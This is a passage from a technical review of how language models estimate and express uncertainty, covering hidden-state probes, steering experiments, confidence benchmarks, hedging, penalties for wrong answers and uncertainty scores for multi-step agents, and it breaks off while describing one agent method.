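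The test conditions also differed from ordinary use. The researchers left out the source passages that came with some of the questions, because the models made too few errors to study when they had them. An office assistant would normally be given the office's policies. The researchers also measured how accuracy rises when a system withholds its most uncertain answers, but no person saw the uncertainty scores or used them to make a decision. The same is true of the other experiments described below, so all of these experiments can show how well a signal predicts errors or changes a model's output, but not whether it improves anyone's decisions.

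### Probes on hidden states

A model processes text in layers, often several dozen. At each layer, it represents each token as a long list of numbers called the token's *hidden state*. A probe usually multiplies each number in a hidden state by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. The probe learns from labelled examples while the model stays unchanged. Sampling ten answers takes up to ten times as much computation as sampling one, but running a trained probe adds almost none.

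An *accuracy probe* learns from answers marked right or wrong. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, used semantic entropy as the label instead. For each training question, they stored a hidden state from the model's most likely answer, sampled ten further answers and computed the semantic entropy of those ten. They divided the questions into a high-entropy and a low-entropy group, choosing the cut-off that made the values within each group as similar as possible, and trained the probe to predict a question's group from its hidden state. Nobody needs to know the right answers, so an organisation could train such a probe on its own users' questions.

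Kossen and colleagues tested five models, including Llama 2 and Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters, on four of the question sets that Farquhar and colleagues had used. Their probes detected errors less well than sampling but, on new tasks, better than accuracy probes. Hidden states carried information about semantic entropy even at the last token of the question, so a system could flag a question before the model begins to answer.

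However, the probe misses the errors that its labels miss. If the model repeats a misconception ten times, the answer is labelled "low entropy" in training, so the probe learns to treat it as safe. An accuracy probe could in principle learn to recognise such an error, because someone has labelled it as wrong.

Hidden states may also contain correct answers that never appear in the output. *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) describes work by Gekhman and colleagues in which a model ranked the correct answer highest internally but systematically failed to give it. According to *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), Mehrafarin and colleagues copied hidden states from a written chain of reasoning into another run and could recover the correct answer even when the chain had ended in a wrong one. *Distilling Self-Consistency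 into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites AUROCs of 0.6 to 0.8 for probes on models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, on questions where the models' stated confidence was hardly better than chance.

A probe with a high AUROC may be detecting information that is also available in the visible text. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tested this on 412 answers in which the model had not yet stated a result after 48 tokens. A probe on the hidden states predicted whether the eventual result would be correct with an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for surface features of the text. But a language model fine-tuned to judge the visible text predicted correctness better than the surface features did, and across questions the hidden states did not beat it. Only 45 of the 412 answers were wrong, so the estimates are imprecise, and the probe's AUROC advantage over surface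 features could plausibly be anywhere from 0.13 to 0.37.

### Do probes carry over to new tasks?

The accuracy probe in Farquhar and colleagues' comparison averaged 0.687 over the 30 combinations of task and model, and it performed worse when its training questions came from a different set than the test questions. *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* cites a similar result from Cencerrado and colleagues, who tried to use the hidden state at the end of a question to predict whether the model would answer correctly. Their probe did better than chance on trivia, but success was harder to predict in mathematics.

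In tests by Kossen and colleagues, probes that predict semantic entropy carried over to new question sets better than probes that predict whether an answer is correct. The researchers suggest this may be because the spread of a model's answers is a property of the model, whereas truth depends on facts outside it. All four question sets ask for facts, so the tests provide little evidence about other types of task.

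More recent results are higher but come from easier conditions. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LProp*, combined hidden states with statistics such as token probabilities to estimate the risk that an answer is wrong. They used Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, two open models from Alibaba, on questions that require several facts or steps. Their estimator beat token entropy, semantic entropy and a semantic entropy probe on all four measures in every setting, including AUROC and the Brier score. But it learned from 512 questions in each setting with marked answers, and most of the alternatives had no such training. An organisation that can mark several hundred of its own cases may get similar benefits. The comparison does not show what would happen if it used the estimator on a different kind of question. (Shi and colleagues also pass hidden states between agents, which a later section covers.)

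Most of these studies use questions with short, known answers, because such answers are easy to mark automatically. A ruling on a contractor's laptop may depend on how two policies interact, and experts asked to label it may disagree. None of the studies tests whether a probe trained on trivia can detect when such a ruling is doubtful.

### A signal can predict errors without affecting the output

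A probe may detect information that does not affect what the model writes. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues found that probes on Gemma could detect both the correctness of an answer and the model's stated confidence at several positions in the text. At some of these positions, however, changing the hidden state had no effect on the confidence the model reported.

Researchers intervene in a model's computation to find out what information it uses. *Steering* adds a chosen vector (a list of numbers) to a hidden state. *Patching* copies a hidden state from one run into another. *Ablation* removes a component's contribution, often by replacing it with an average.

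In Xia and colleagues' scheme, a signal that the model uses while it writes belongs to the first level of propagation. Stopping an answer because of a probe's score belongs to the second level, because it requires a separate program that the organisation must build and maintain.

### Interventions on partly written reasoning

When a model reasons in writing, its uncertainty can change abruptly. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) measured this by returning to each token of an answer, substituting other likely tokens and letting the model finish the text many times. In GPT-3.5, a single token could move the model from low to high confidence in a final answer. Analysing one answer this way can require millions of tokens.

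Zur, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *Are language models aware of the road not taken?*, asked whether hidden states reflect these alternative paths. They used Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model from Meta. In one of their examples, a book sold for 27.50 makes a 10% profit, and the model must calculate the profit or loss if it sells for 25.75. The book cost 25.00, so the right answer is a 3% profit. The model calculated the cost correctly but wrote "loss" at token 114, and continuations from that point almost always ended with a 3% loss.

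To steer the model towards the right answer, "3% profit", the researchers averaged the hidden states of 500 attempts that ended in that answer and subtracted the average of 500 that ended in something else. They added the difference to the hidden states from a chosen token onwards and let the model finish the text ten times. Steering often produced the right answer when it began before token 114, but almost never when it began later. Across token positions, the success of steering correlated moderately (0.57) with the model's probability of reaching the right answer from that position without steering.

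Zur and colleagues also trained a probe to predict the distribution of final answers from Llama's hidden state at each token. Its average error was 0.11, on a scale where 0 is perfect and a uniform guess scores 1.53. A probe trained on another model's hidden states for the same text, those of Gemma 2 2B, had an error of 0.19. The researchers interpret the difference as evidence that Llama's hidden states contain information beyond the text. Part of the difference may instead arise because the smaller Gemma model represents the text less well.

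The evidence is preliminary. The steering experiment used four questions and the probe used ten, and Zur and colleagues presented the work as a workshop poster. The results suggest that a system designed to correct a model's reasoning should intervene early, because the alternatives may have disappeared after a certain word.

### How a model computes the confidence it reports

Many users can see only the confidence that a model states in words or numbers. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues at Google DeepMind investigated where this stated confidence comes from. Their prompt contained a question, the model's own answer, a line break, a request to rate the answer, and a final colon after which the rating appeared. The model might compute the rating at the colon from the question and answer, or it might assess the answer as soon as it ends and retrieve that assessment later. A model's hidden states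 at each position depend only on the text up to that position, so anything stored at the line break was computed without the request for a rating.

The researchers tested these two accounts on Gemma 3 27B by changing the hidden state at the line break or limiting what later tokens could attend to.

| What the researchers changed | What followed |
|---|---|
| Added a vector for high or low confidence at the line break | Stated confidence rose or fell |
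| Replaced the answer's tokens with an average, then restored the original state at the line break | Confidence fell to the lowest class, then partly recovered |
| Replaced the state at the line break with an average | The rating changed in some cases |
| Copied the state at the line break from a low-confidence case into a high-confidence case | Stated confidence fell, although the question and answer stayed the same |
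| Stopped the colon from reading the question and answer | About 10% of ratings changed, no more than in a control test |
| Stopped the colon from reading the line break, in a shortened prompt | Up to 21% of ratings changed |

Steering, patching and copying had no comparable effect one token after the line break. Together, the results favour the second account. The assessment forms at the line break in the middle layers of the model and reaches the colon in later ones. However, the effects were partial, and the last intervention in the table had no effect in the original, longer prompt, perhaps because the information also travelled through the tokens in between. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues therefore call retrieval the dominant mechanism, but not the only one. They found the same pattern in Qwen 2.5 7B and, with one exception, in Magistral Small, a reasoning model with 24 billion parameters.

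The stored assessment contains information that the token probabilities do not. Six measures based on these probabilities explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while the hidden state at the line break explained 38%. Changing the hidden state just before the answer, which determines the answer's first token, did not change the stated confidence. The researchers conclude that the model evaluates how well the answer fits the question. However, stated confidence was no better than average token probability at finding errors, with an AUROC of 0.71 compared with 0.75.

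In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) searched Qwen 2.5 3B and Llama 3.2 3B for the *circuits* that inflate confidence ratings. A circuit is a small set of connected components that performs a task, and earlier studies had traced circuits for abilities such as recalling facts about entities. Zhao and colleagues took wrong answers that a model had rated highly and replaced each with the correct one. In some cases the rating fell sharply, and they used these cases to trace which components had raised it. Fewer than 0.6% of the connections between components accounted for most of the effect, and cutting them reduced the model's bias toward high over low numbers by 74–79%.

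They then altered ten of these components while the model rated all its answers to a set of factual questions. The best setting for each model lowered the ECE from 0.492 to 0.111 for Qwen and from 0.570 to 0.018 for Llama. A similar change in a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen lowered it from 0.647 to 0.068.

Llama's very low ECE calls for caution, because a model that gives every answer its average success rate also has an ECE near zero. A milder intervention left Llama with a higher ECE (0.063) but a better Brier score (0.146, against 0.161 with the stronger intervention). The answers were the same in both cases, so the stronger intervention probably reduced the resolution term in Murphy's decomposition. It lowered the average rating but made the ratings less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones.

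### When a model acts on its own confidence

When a model declines to answer questions it is likely to get wrong, its user does not have to read a confidence score. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues tested whether models do this without special training. They first recorded each model's confidence on the multiple-choice questions, then asked the same questions again with abstaining as a fifth option. They told the models that some questions might have no correct answer, although every question had one.

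GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions. Its confidence in the first round, when it had no option to abstain, predicted these choices much better than the question's difficulty or subject did. Each additional 10 points of confidence lowered the chance of abstaining by about 12 points, and the model was equally likely to answer or abstain at 77% confidence. Gemma 3 27B, an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model and DeepSeek's 671-billion-parameter model showed similar patterns. Llama 3.1 70B was excluded from the analysis because it abstained on only 4% of the questions.

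The confidence the models stated in words also helped predict when they would abstain, even after the researchers controlled for token probabilities. It was, however, worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. The signals that guide a model's behaviour may therefore differ from those that best predict its errors.

To get causal evidence, the researchers steered Gemma rather than GPT-4o, whose hidden states they could not access. They built a steering vector from 25 high-confidence and 25 low-confidence questions. Gemma abstained on 66.5% of questions when steered strongly towards low confidence and on 7.0% when steered equally strongly towards high confidence. Its accuracy on the questions it answered differed much less (59.2% and 53.7%, respectively), so steering mainly changed how often it answered.

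The researchers attributed 67% of the effect to a shift in confidence towards the real options and 26% to a change in the rule for abstaining. This split is hard to interpret because their measure of the shift includes the probability of the abstain option, and the model abstains when that probability is high. The steering vector was based on the same comparison. It shows that an internal direction controls abstention, but not how far that direction represents confidence in the answer and how far it represents readiness to abstain. For GPT-4o, the researchers avoided this problem by measuring confidence before the model could abstain, but those results are correlations.

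GPT-4o's threshold for abstaining also may not suit its user. The option to abstain reduced the model's wrong answers from 36.3% to 13.4% of the questions, but it also reduced right answers from 63.7% to 30.0%. If each abstention leads to a check that counts as a loss of 1, and each wrong answer counts as a loss of 10, the option reduces the average loss per question from 3.63 to 1.91. Checking every answer would reduce it to 1.

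A user could instead write a threshold into the prompt. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues told the models to abstain whenever their confidence was below a stated percentage, and both the percentage and the models' earlier confidence strongly affected how often they abstained. However, the original instruction failed for Gemma, which abstained on fewer than 5% of the questions at thresholds below 80% and on only about a third above that. The researchers generated 20 paraphrases and chose one that made Gemma abstain every time at a threshold of 100%. Anyone who relies on such an instruction therefore has to test its exact wording on the model they are using.

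## Benchmark tests of the confidence that models state

An organisation that uses a commercial model over the internet cannot see the model's hidden states and often cannot see its token probabilities, but it can still ask the model how sure it is. Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers, show how closely the model's stated confidence matches its accuracy.

### Asking for confidence and scoring the reply

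*Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) uses short stories to compare three forms of stated confidence. Each story comes with a yes/no question. If the story leaves the question open, a model can write that something "might" be so, reply "I don't know", or give a low score on a scale from 1 to 5.

Percentages are the easiest form to score because a Brier score can be computed directly from the number and the outcome. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked models for an answer from A to D and a whole number from 0 to 100, explaining that 50 means a coin flip and 25 a random guess. Benchmarks need a convention for converting phrases to numbers and for scoring refusals, which have no number. ConfidenceBench scores a refusal as a random answer with 25% confidence. In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues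 (2025) treat a refusal as zero confidence when they compute AUROC and leave it out when they compute the ECE.

ConfidenceBench scores refusals the same way as admissions of ignorance, which can distort its results. Most refusals came from questions about the exact words of well-known books, and most of those refusals cited copyright, so the model may have known the answer.

A model's stated confidence can match its accuracy or its internal signal without matching both. An office assistant that always states its average success rate is calibrated, but its stated confidence doesn't reflect that its samples agree on some questions and vary on others. If the assistant instead repeats an outdated spending limit in every sample and says it is 95% sure, its stated confidence matches its internal signal, but its answer is wrong.

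Researchers sometimes conflate whether a model's hedges match its internal confidence with whether they match its accuracy. Tao and colleagues found that a good prompt made hedges fairly well calibrated. They contrast this with the finding by Yona and colleagues (2024) that hedges failed to track the consistency of a model's sampled answers, whatever the prompt. Both findings can be true, because Tao and colleagues compared hedges with accuracy, while Yona and colleagues compared them with an internal signal. *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation* (Liu, Zong and colleagues, 2025) still described it as unclear whether models reliably use such phrases to reflect their intrinsic confidence. A review by Steyvers and Peters, summarised in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026), found a persistent gap between stated confidence and token probabilities, with stated confidence less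 reliable and more prone to overconfidence.

### Results for the models of 2026

*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) audits models from six laboratories, which answer questions as agents. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol stated 90–100% confidence in almost all its answers. In the audit's "clean" condition, it gave 123 answers in this range. Its stated confidence in them averaged 98.5%, but 82.9% were right. Results were similar in the "buried" condition (98.4% stated, 81.4% right). Anthropic's Fable 5 spread its answers more widely across the confidence range.

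If C = 1 and L = 10, a user who trusts GPT-5.6 Sol's stated confidence and skips the check would lose an average of 1.71 per answer, compared with 1 if they checked.

High confidence was more trustworthy in a test on mathematical proofs. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reported the lowest ECEs for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1, both at 0.12, and Claude Opus 4.5, at 0.13. At the highest confidence level, the gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.008 for GPT-5.2, 0.05 for Opus 4.5 and 0.12 for Gemini 3.1. GPT-5.6 Sol, a later model from the same company as GPT-5.2, had a gap of almost 0.16 in the top band of the audit. The tasks and scales differ too much to say that calibration got worse between the two models, but the results show that good calibration on one task is no reason to skip testing on another.

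ConfidenceBench tested 15 models three times each on 200 unpublished questions. These were divided equally among spatial puzzles, exact calculations, questions about particular words in books, and "unknowable" questions, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a given day. A volunteer answered the same questions with internet access and one minute for each. The table shows a selection of the results. The last two columns are calculated from the results and give the Brier score that each would have had by stating its own average accuracy every time, and how much its actual stated confidence improved on that score.

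| Model or person | Accuracy | Brier score | Brier score if always stating the average | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 | 0.079 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 | 0.040 |
| Volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.208 | 0.103 |
| GPT-5 (standard reasoning) | 76.6% | 0.117 | 0.179 | 0.062 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.191 | 0.220 | 0.029 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 | −0.120 |

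Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro have the same Brier score for different reasons. Gemini answered more questions correctly, which lowers (improves) its score whatever confidence it states. Opus gained about twice as much as Gemini from varying its confidence between questions, and the volunteer gained the most from this. Flash-Lite would have scored much better if it had stated 55% confidence on every question.

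ffrench-Constant and colleagues use a different yardstick, the score of 0.1875 that a random guesser gets by always stating 25%. Five models did worse, including Opus 4.1. But a guesser's low score comes from being wrong so predictably. Opus 4.1's confidence does carry some information, as its improvement over its own average shows, and the guesser's carries none.

Small differences in scores on this benchmark mean little, because it has only 200 questions and the human baseline is a single person. The effect of reasoning is unsettled. GPT-5 scored 0.141 with low reasoning effort, 0.117 with the standard setting and 0.121 with high effort, so some extra reasoning seems to help. But an earlier benchmark, AbstentionBench, found that training models to reason can make them worse at declining questions that have no answer.

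### Turning hedges into numbers

People rarely ask a model for a percentage, so Tao and colleagues studied how models hedge in ordinary sentences. They had four models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, express answers to 200 factual questions at five levels of confidence. They sampled 10,000 of the sentences and paid five people to rate each from 0 to 100.

Many raters ignored the instructions, for instance by scoring a refusal 100 instead of 0. The researchers identified raters who had scored refusals correctly, calculated the average and spread of their ratings at each level, and discarded every rating more than one standard deviation from that average. This left 12,762 of 50,000 ratings. The test set contains the 1,622 sentences that kept at least three ratings, and each sentence's score is the average of those ratings.

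A small language model then learned to convert hedges into numbers by training on other rated sentences. Its typical error on the test set was about 7 points, compared with about 14 for GPT-5 on the same task. The error was this low partly because the filtering had removed much of the disagreement between readers. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that both 30% and 70% would be reasonable readings of "I believe the answer is apple". The model predicts the average reading of a filtered group, and an individual employee's reading may be far from that average.

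The researchers used the converter to compare hedges with percentages on SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions. These results are from 2025.

| Model | AUROC, ordinary prompt | AUROC, told to hedge when unsure | AUROC, asked for a percentage |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.72 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.49 |

No single form of stated confidence was best for both GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5's percentages were useful for judging which answers were right, but its hedges were almost useless. The reverse was true for Claude Sonnet 4, as long as the prompt asked for hedges.

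An organisation could also look up what a phrase means when a particular model uses it. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) lists the average probability that goes with each of GPT-4o's phrases on a set of science questions. "I think" is at 71%, "almost certain" at 68% and "pretty clear" at 36%. A converter trained on human ratings would put these phrases in a different order, because it measures what a reader is likely to understand rather than how the model uses them.

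All these tests score the sentence in which a model states its confidence, but they do not record whether anyone who read that sentence checked the answer. Finding that out requires experiments with people, which a later section covers.

### Should models hedge as people do?

Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, argue that research on stated confidence has paid too little attention to how people express confidence. Of the 40 papers they surveyed, 61% used numbers to express it, and only 16% considered hedges that form a natural part of the answer.

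People hedge to report probabilities, but also to be polite, especially to someone of higher status, or to avoid blame. Listeners allow for this. In one experiment that Ulmer and colleagues cite, people took "possible" to mean a higher probability when it referred to deafness than when it referred to insomnia, although the two were equally common. Across studies, readings of "possible" range from 17% to 89%. Numbers have a similar problem, since a listener may take "50%" as a rough figure but "52%" as the result of a calculation. A model's percentage can therefore suggest a precision it doesn't have.

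Models learn from text that contains all these habits, and their hedges also depend on the social setting. Ulmer and colleagues put the same 250 trivia questions to six commercial models while assigning them roles, such as an employee trying to impress a boss. Models speaking as a citizen to a monarch almost always expressed uncertainty, while in a neutral setting many did not. Calibration also varied drastically between roles. The researchers wrote the role descriptions by hand, and other wordings might have given different results. Still, a benchmark score from one neutral prompt doesn't cover every setting in which people use the model.

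Ulmer and colleagues recommend that a model use similar phrases for similar probabilities across conversations, adapt to the person it is talking to, and choose between words and numbers according to the task. They advise against copying polite hedging and propose judging calibration by the outcomes of a listener's choices. The first two recommendations can conflict. If a model expresses the same probability as "probably" to one employee and "I'd check this" to another, each may understand it better, but an auditor reading the stored answers cannot tell that the two were equally uncertain.

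### Intervals in place of a single number

A probability of 50% can reflect either chance or missing knowledge. Yang, Muandet and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing LLM's Higher-order Uncertainty via Imprecise Probabilities*, call these cases indifference and ignorance. A single number can't distinguish them, so they ask the model for the lowest probability it considers plausible for each answer and the highest it considers defensible.

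If the office assistant has found that a manager grants half of all requests of a certain kind, it might give 48–52% to both "allowed" and "refused". If it has found no relevant rule, it might give 10–90% to both. Yang and colleagues measure ignorance as 1 minus the sum of the lower probabilities, which is 0.04 for the narrow intervals and 0.80 for the wide ones.

To test whether models can make this distinction, the researchers gave GPT-5 mini examples of encoded words and had it work out the encoding rule. They randomly changed some letters in the examples to lower case and accepted answers in either case, so that several answers were right. Increasing this randomness raised the model's ordinary stated uncertainty but hardly affected the interval measure. As the number of examples increased, the model's errors and the interval measure both fell, but its ordinary stated uncertainty did not.

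On real questions, the benefit depended on the model. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, intervals raised the AUROC from 0.73 to 0.79 on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam, and from 0.67 to 0.71 on a set of unambiguous factual questions. For GPT-5, the AUROC barely changed, going from 0.859 to 0.862 on MMLU-Pro and from 0.776 to 0.771 on the factual questions. AUROC measures only ranking, so these figures don't show whether the true frequencies fall inside the intervals.

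An interval can also leave a user without a decision. If the probability of error is 5–30% and the threshold for checking is 10%, the cost-loss rule favors checking at the top of the interval and not checking at the bottom. The user then needs a second rule, such as acting on the highest probability in the interval, which here means checking.

### Why ordinary scoring rewards guessing

Most benchmarks don't measure confidence. They give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that this scoring helps explain why models keep stating falsehoods with confidence. They also argue that the falsehoods arise in the first place partly because some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern that a model could learn. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, they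 expect a model fresh from its initial training to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know", but developers who want high benchmark scores have a reason not to do this.

If a model has a 30% chance of answering a question correctly and the benchmark does not penalize errors, a guess earns 0.3 points on average and an abstention earns 0, so guessing is better. If the benchmark deducts one point for an error, a guess earns 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 points on average, so abstaining is better. In general, if the benchmark sets a confidence target *t* and deducts *t*/(1 − *t*) points for an error, answering is better than abstaining only when the chance of being right is above *t*.

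| Target | Penalty for an error | Average score for guessing at 30% | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.30 | Guess |
| 20% | 0.25 | 0.125 | Guess |
| 50% | 1 | −0.40 | Abstain |
| 90% | 9 | −6.00 | Abstain |

This is another form of the cost-loss rule. If an abstention leads to a check that costs 1 and an error costs 10, a right answer saves 1 compared with abstaining and a wrong answer costs 9 more, as in the last row.

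The scoring can also reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose both know the answers to 70 out of 100 questions. On the remaining 30, one model abstains and the other guesses, getting nine right. Ordinary scoring gives the guesser 79 points and the cautious model 70. With a penalty of one point per error, the guesser's 21 errors reduce its score to 58, while the cautious model still gets 70. Kalai and colleagues conclude that adding a few specialised tests for false statements won't be enough, and that the main benchmarks have to change their scoring. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists several main benchmarks that give no credit for expressing uncertainty, including MMLU-Pro, GPQA and SWE-bench.

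The arithmetic correctly describes an incentive but doesn't measure how much that incentive has shaped any particular model. GPT-4o, after all, abstained on more than half of the questions in the experiment described earlier when it had the option. A penalty also works only if the model can recognise the questions that it has a 30% chance of answering correctly. A model that is 98% sure of answers that are right 83% of the time would keep answering even with a target of 90%.

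### Training for calibrated expression

Common training methods push models towards sounding confident. Developers often train a *reward model* on people's preferences between answers and use its scores to train the language model. Ulmer and colleagues describe a study by Zhou and colleagues in which reward models scored plain statements higher than statements with emphatic phrases such as "I'm certain", and gave hedged statements negative scores. The effect on stated percentages may differ, since Tian and colleagues (2023) found that this kind of training made them better calibrated, even though it made token probabilities less calibrated.

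Penalties for errors can be part of training as well as testing. Wu and colleagues put a confidence target in each prompt and applied the matching penalty, but their model behaved much the same at every target. He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, traced this failure to a routine step in the training. The model writes several answers to each question. The procedure then subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If six of ten answers are right and the penalty is 1, right answers end up at 0.82 and wrong ones at −1.22. With a penalty of 9, the values are the same because the division removes the difference in scale, so the model never learns that errors matter more at a higher target.

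He and colleagues left out the division. The values then become 0.8 and −1.2 for a penalty of 1, and 4 and −6 for a penalty of 9. Questions with high targets could then dominate the training and make it unstable, so the researchers gradually scaled down all rewards at high targets. This scaling doesn't change the point at which answering becomes worthwhile.

He and colleagues tested a version of Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters on eight benchmarks. As the target accuracy rose from 10% to 90%, the model's abstentions rose from about 19% to 49% of questions, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. The model had learned to respond to the target, but it fell 9 points short at 90%, so a user with C = 1 and L = 10, who needs 90%, would still have to check every answer. Abstaining more often reduced wrong answers from roughly 26% to 10% of all questions, but it also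 reduced right answers from roughly 55% to 41%. The researchers report that the model largely kept its general abilities, compared with one trained in the usual way.

Tao and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to hedge without being asked. They sampled ten of its answers to each of 200 SimpleQA questions, measured how much the answers varied in meaning, and trained the model on sentences with a matching level of confidence. On NQ-Open, a set of real search questions, the AUROC of its hedges rose from 0.50 to 0.73 and the ECE fell from 0.44 to 0.28. On the remaining SimpleQA questions, the AUROC rose only from 0.48 to 0.58 and the ECE fell only from 0.78 to 0.76. The gain on these harder questions may be small partly because an error that the model repeats consistently counts as low uncertainty in the training signal, as it does in the labels for semantic entropy probes.

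## Tests of systems in which one step relies on another

The benchmarks in the last section score one answer at a time. An office assistant may have to search for a policy, pick out the relevant rule, apply it to the employee's case, draft a reply and file a purchase request. If each of these five steps is right 95% of the time and their errors are independent, all five are right 0.95⁵ ≈ 77% of the time. For twenty such steps, the figure is 36%.

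### Why the product is a poor estimate

Steps rarely fail independently. If each of the five steps is right 95% of the time, the accuracy of the whole chain can be anywhere from 75%, when no two steps fail on the same question, to 95%, when all five fail on the same questions, such as those about contractors. Assuming independence gives a figure near the bottom of that range.

Shared errors do more damage when one step checks another. If two agents are each wrong on 5% of questions, they are both wrong on 0.25% of questions when their errors are independent, but on 5% when they fail on the same questions. Lin and colleagues note that agents with the same base model, prior knowledge or retrieval pipeline may reproduce the same error, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

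Multiplying the steps' accuracies also assumes that no error is corrected later and that every step is necessary. If later steps repair half of all errors, each step is in effect right 97.5% of the time, and the chain is right 88% of the time. If the answer depends on only three of the five steps, the chain is right 86% of the time.

But an agent doesn't always recover from an error. *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (Zhang, Choubey and colleagues, 2026) describes a "spiral of hallucination", in which an agent writes a mistaken belief into its record and treats it as an established fact in later steps. Asking the agent to review its own work doesn't reliably correct errors either, according to Lin and colleagues, and it adds uncertainty about how well the agent judges itself.

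### Scoring a whole run

Many agents work in a loop: they write a thought, take an action such as a search, read the result and start again. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *SAUP*, combine the uncertainty of all these steps into one score, giving more weight to steps where the agent seems to have lost its way:

*uncertainty of the run = √(average over all steps of (weight × step uncertainty)²)*

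Each step's uncertainty comes from the token probabilities of its thought and action. In the plain version of the method, a step's weight is the sum of two distances in meaning, one between the question and the run so far, and the other between the action and its result. Suppose the office assistant takes three steps, each with an uncertainty of 0.5. Two have a weight of 1, and the third has a weight of 2 because a search for contractor rules returned a page about hotel bookings. The score is √((0.25 + 0.25 + 1)/3) ≈ 0.71, compared with 0.5 if all weights were 1.

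A learned version uses the sequence of distances to estimate whether the agent is on the right path, somewhat off it or far off it. People have to label example runs to train it. On StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions that require several unstated facts, this version had an AUROC of 0.78 with Llama 3 70B. The unweighted formula had 0.63, and semantic entropy, which uses only the final step, had 0.61. But with GPT-4o on HotpotQA, whose questions combine facts from several articles, a plain average over the steps did as well as the learned version (0.781 against 0.778).

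An average can hide one very risky step. If one run has nine steps at a risk of 0.1 and one at 0.9, and another has ten steps at 0.2, the averages are 0.18 and 0.20, so the second run looks slightly riskier. The formula in SAUP squares the values before averaging and then takes the square root, which gives 0.30 and 0.20. *TRACER* (Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) goes further by averaging only the worst steps and combining the result with the single worst value. With the worst fifth of steps and equal weights, the scores are 0.70 and 0.20.

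TRACER sets the risk of each step to the largest of four signals: improbable wording, repetition of earlier steps, a mismatch between an action and the tool's response, and a mismatch between the agent's message and the user's reply. An agent stuck in a loop can therefore receive a high score even if every sentence it writes is highly probable. Tayebati and colleagues tested the method on customer-service conversations in retail, air travel and telecoms, and report AUROCs that were, in the best case, 37% higher than those of other measures.

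### Separating a step's own uncertainty from what it inherits

A single score for the run doesn't show where the uncertainty began. Duan, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2025), in *UProp*, split the uncertainty of each decision into two parts:

*total uncertainty = uncertainty given the earlier decisions + uncertainty inherited from them*

Suppose the office assistant first chooses which policy applies and is equally likely to pick the procurement policy or the travel policy. It always answers "allowed" under the procurement policy and "forbidden" under the travel policy, so its answer has zero entropy once it has chosen a policy. Across repeated runs, however, half the answers are "allowed" and half are "forbidden", which is one bit of uncertainty, all inherited from the choice of policy. Someone who measured only the last step would conclude that the assistant was certain.

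Measuring inherited uncertainty exactly would mean exploring every path the agent could have taken, and the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of steps. Duan and colleagues instead sample ten complete runs, with ten alternative decisions at each step. If the alternatives at one step closely resemble the decision the agent took, their method treats the next step as inheriting little uncertainty. The method compares the text of the decisions and assumes that similar decisions lead to similar consequences. "Contractors may buy laptops" and "Contractors may not buy laptops" are nearly identical as text, so the method could underestimate how much their consequences differ.

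The researchers tested five models on tasks in a Linux operating system, such as finding a particular file. UProp's average AUROC was 0.771, compared with 0.748 for the best existing measure, averaged over the steps. On StrategyQA, UProp scored 0.628 and the existing measure 0.593, so even UProp was only moderately useful there. Leaving out the uncertainty inherited from earlier steps lowered the AUROC on the operating-system tasks by 4 to 7 points. Most of the uncertainty in the first few decisions usually came from the step itself, while in later decisions most of it was inherited. A monitor that examines each step in isolation therefore misses the most uncertainty in the longest runs.

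### Keeping doubts in memory

SAUP, TRACER and UProp estimate the risk that a run will fail, but they don't change what the agent does. The method of Zhang and colleagues, AUQ, makes the agent act on its doubts:

1. At each step, the agent proposes an action, states its confidence from 0 to 1 and explains its doubts in a sentence or two.
2. If the confidence reaches a threshold, usually 0.8 or higher, the agent carries out the action. The confidence and the explanation stay in its memory, where later steps can read them.
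3. If the confidence is lower, the agent drops the proposal, rereads its own explanation and writes three new proposals that address the concerns.
4. Each distinct action scores the sum of the confidence values behind it, divided by three. If two proposals are to search again, with 0.9 and 0.8, and one is to answer at once, with 0.95, searching wins by 0.57 to 0.32.
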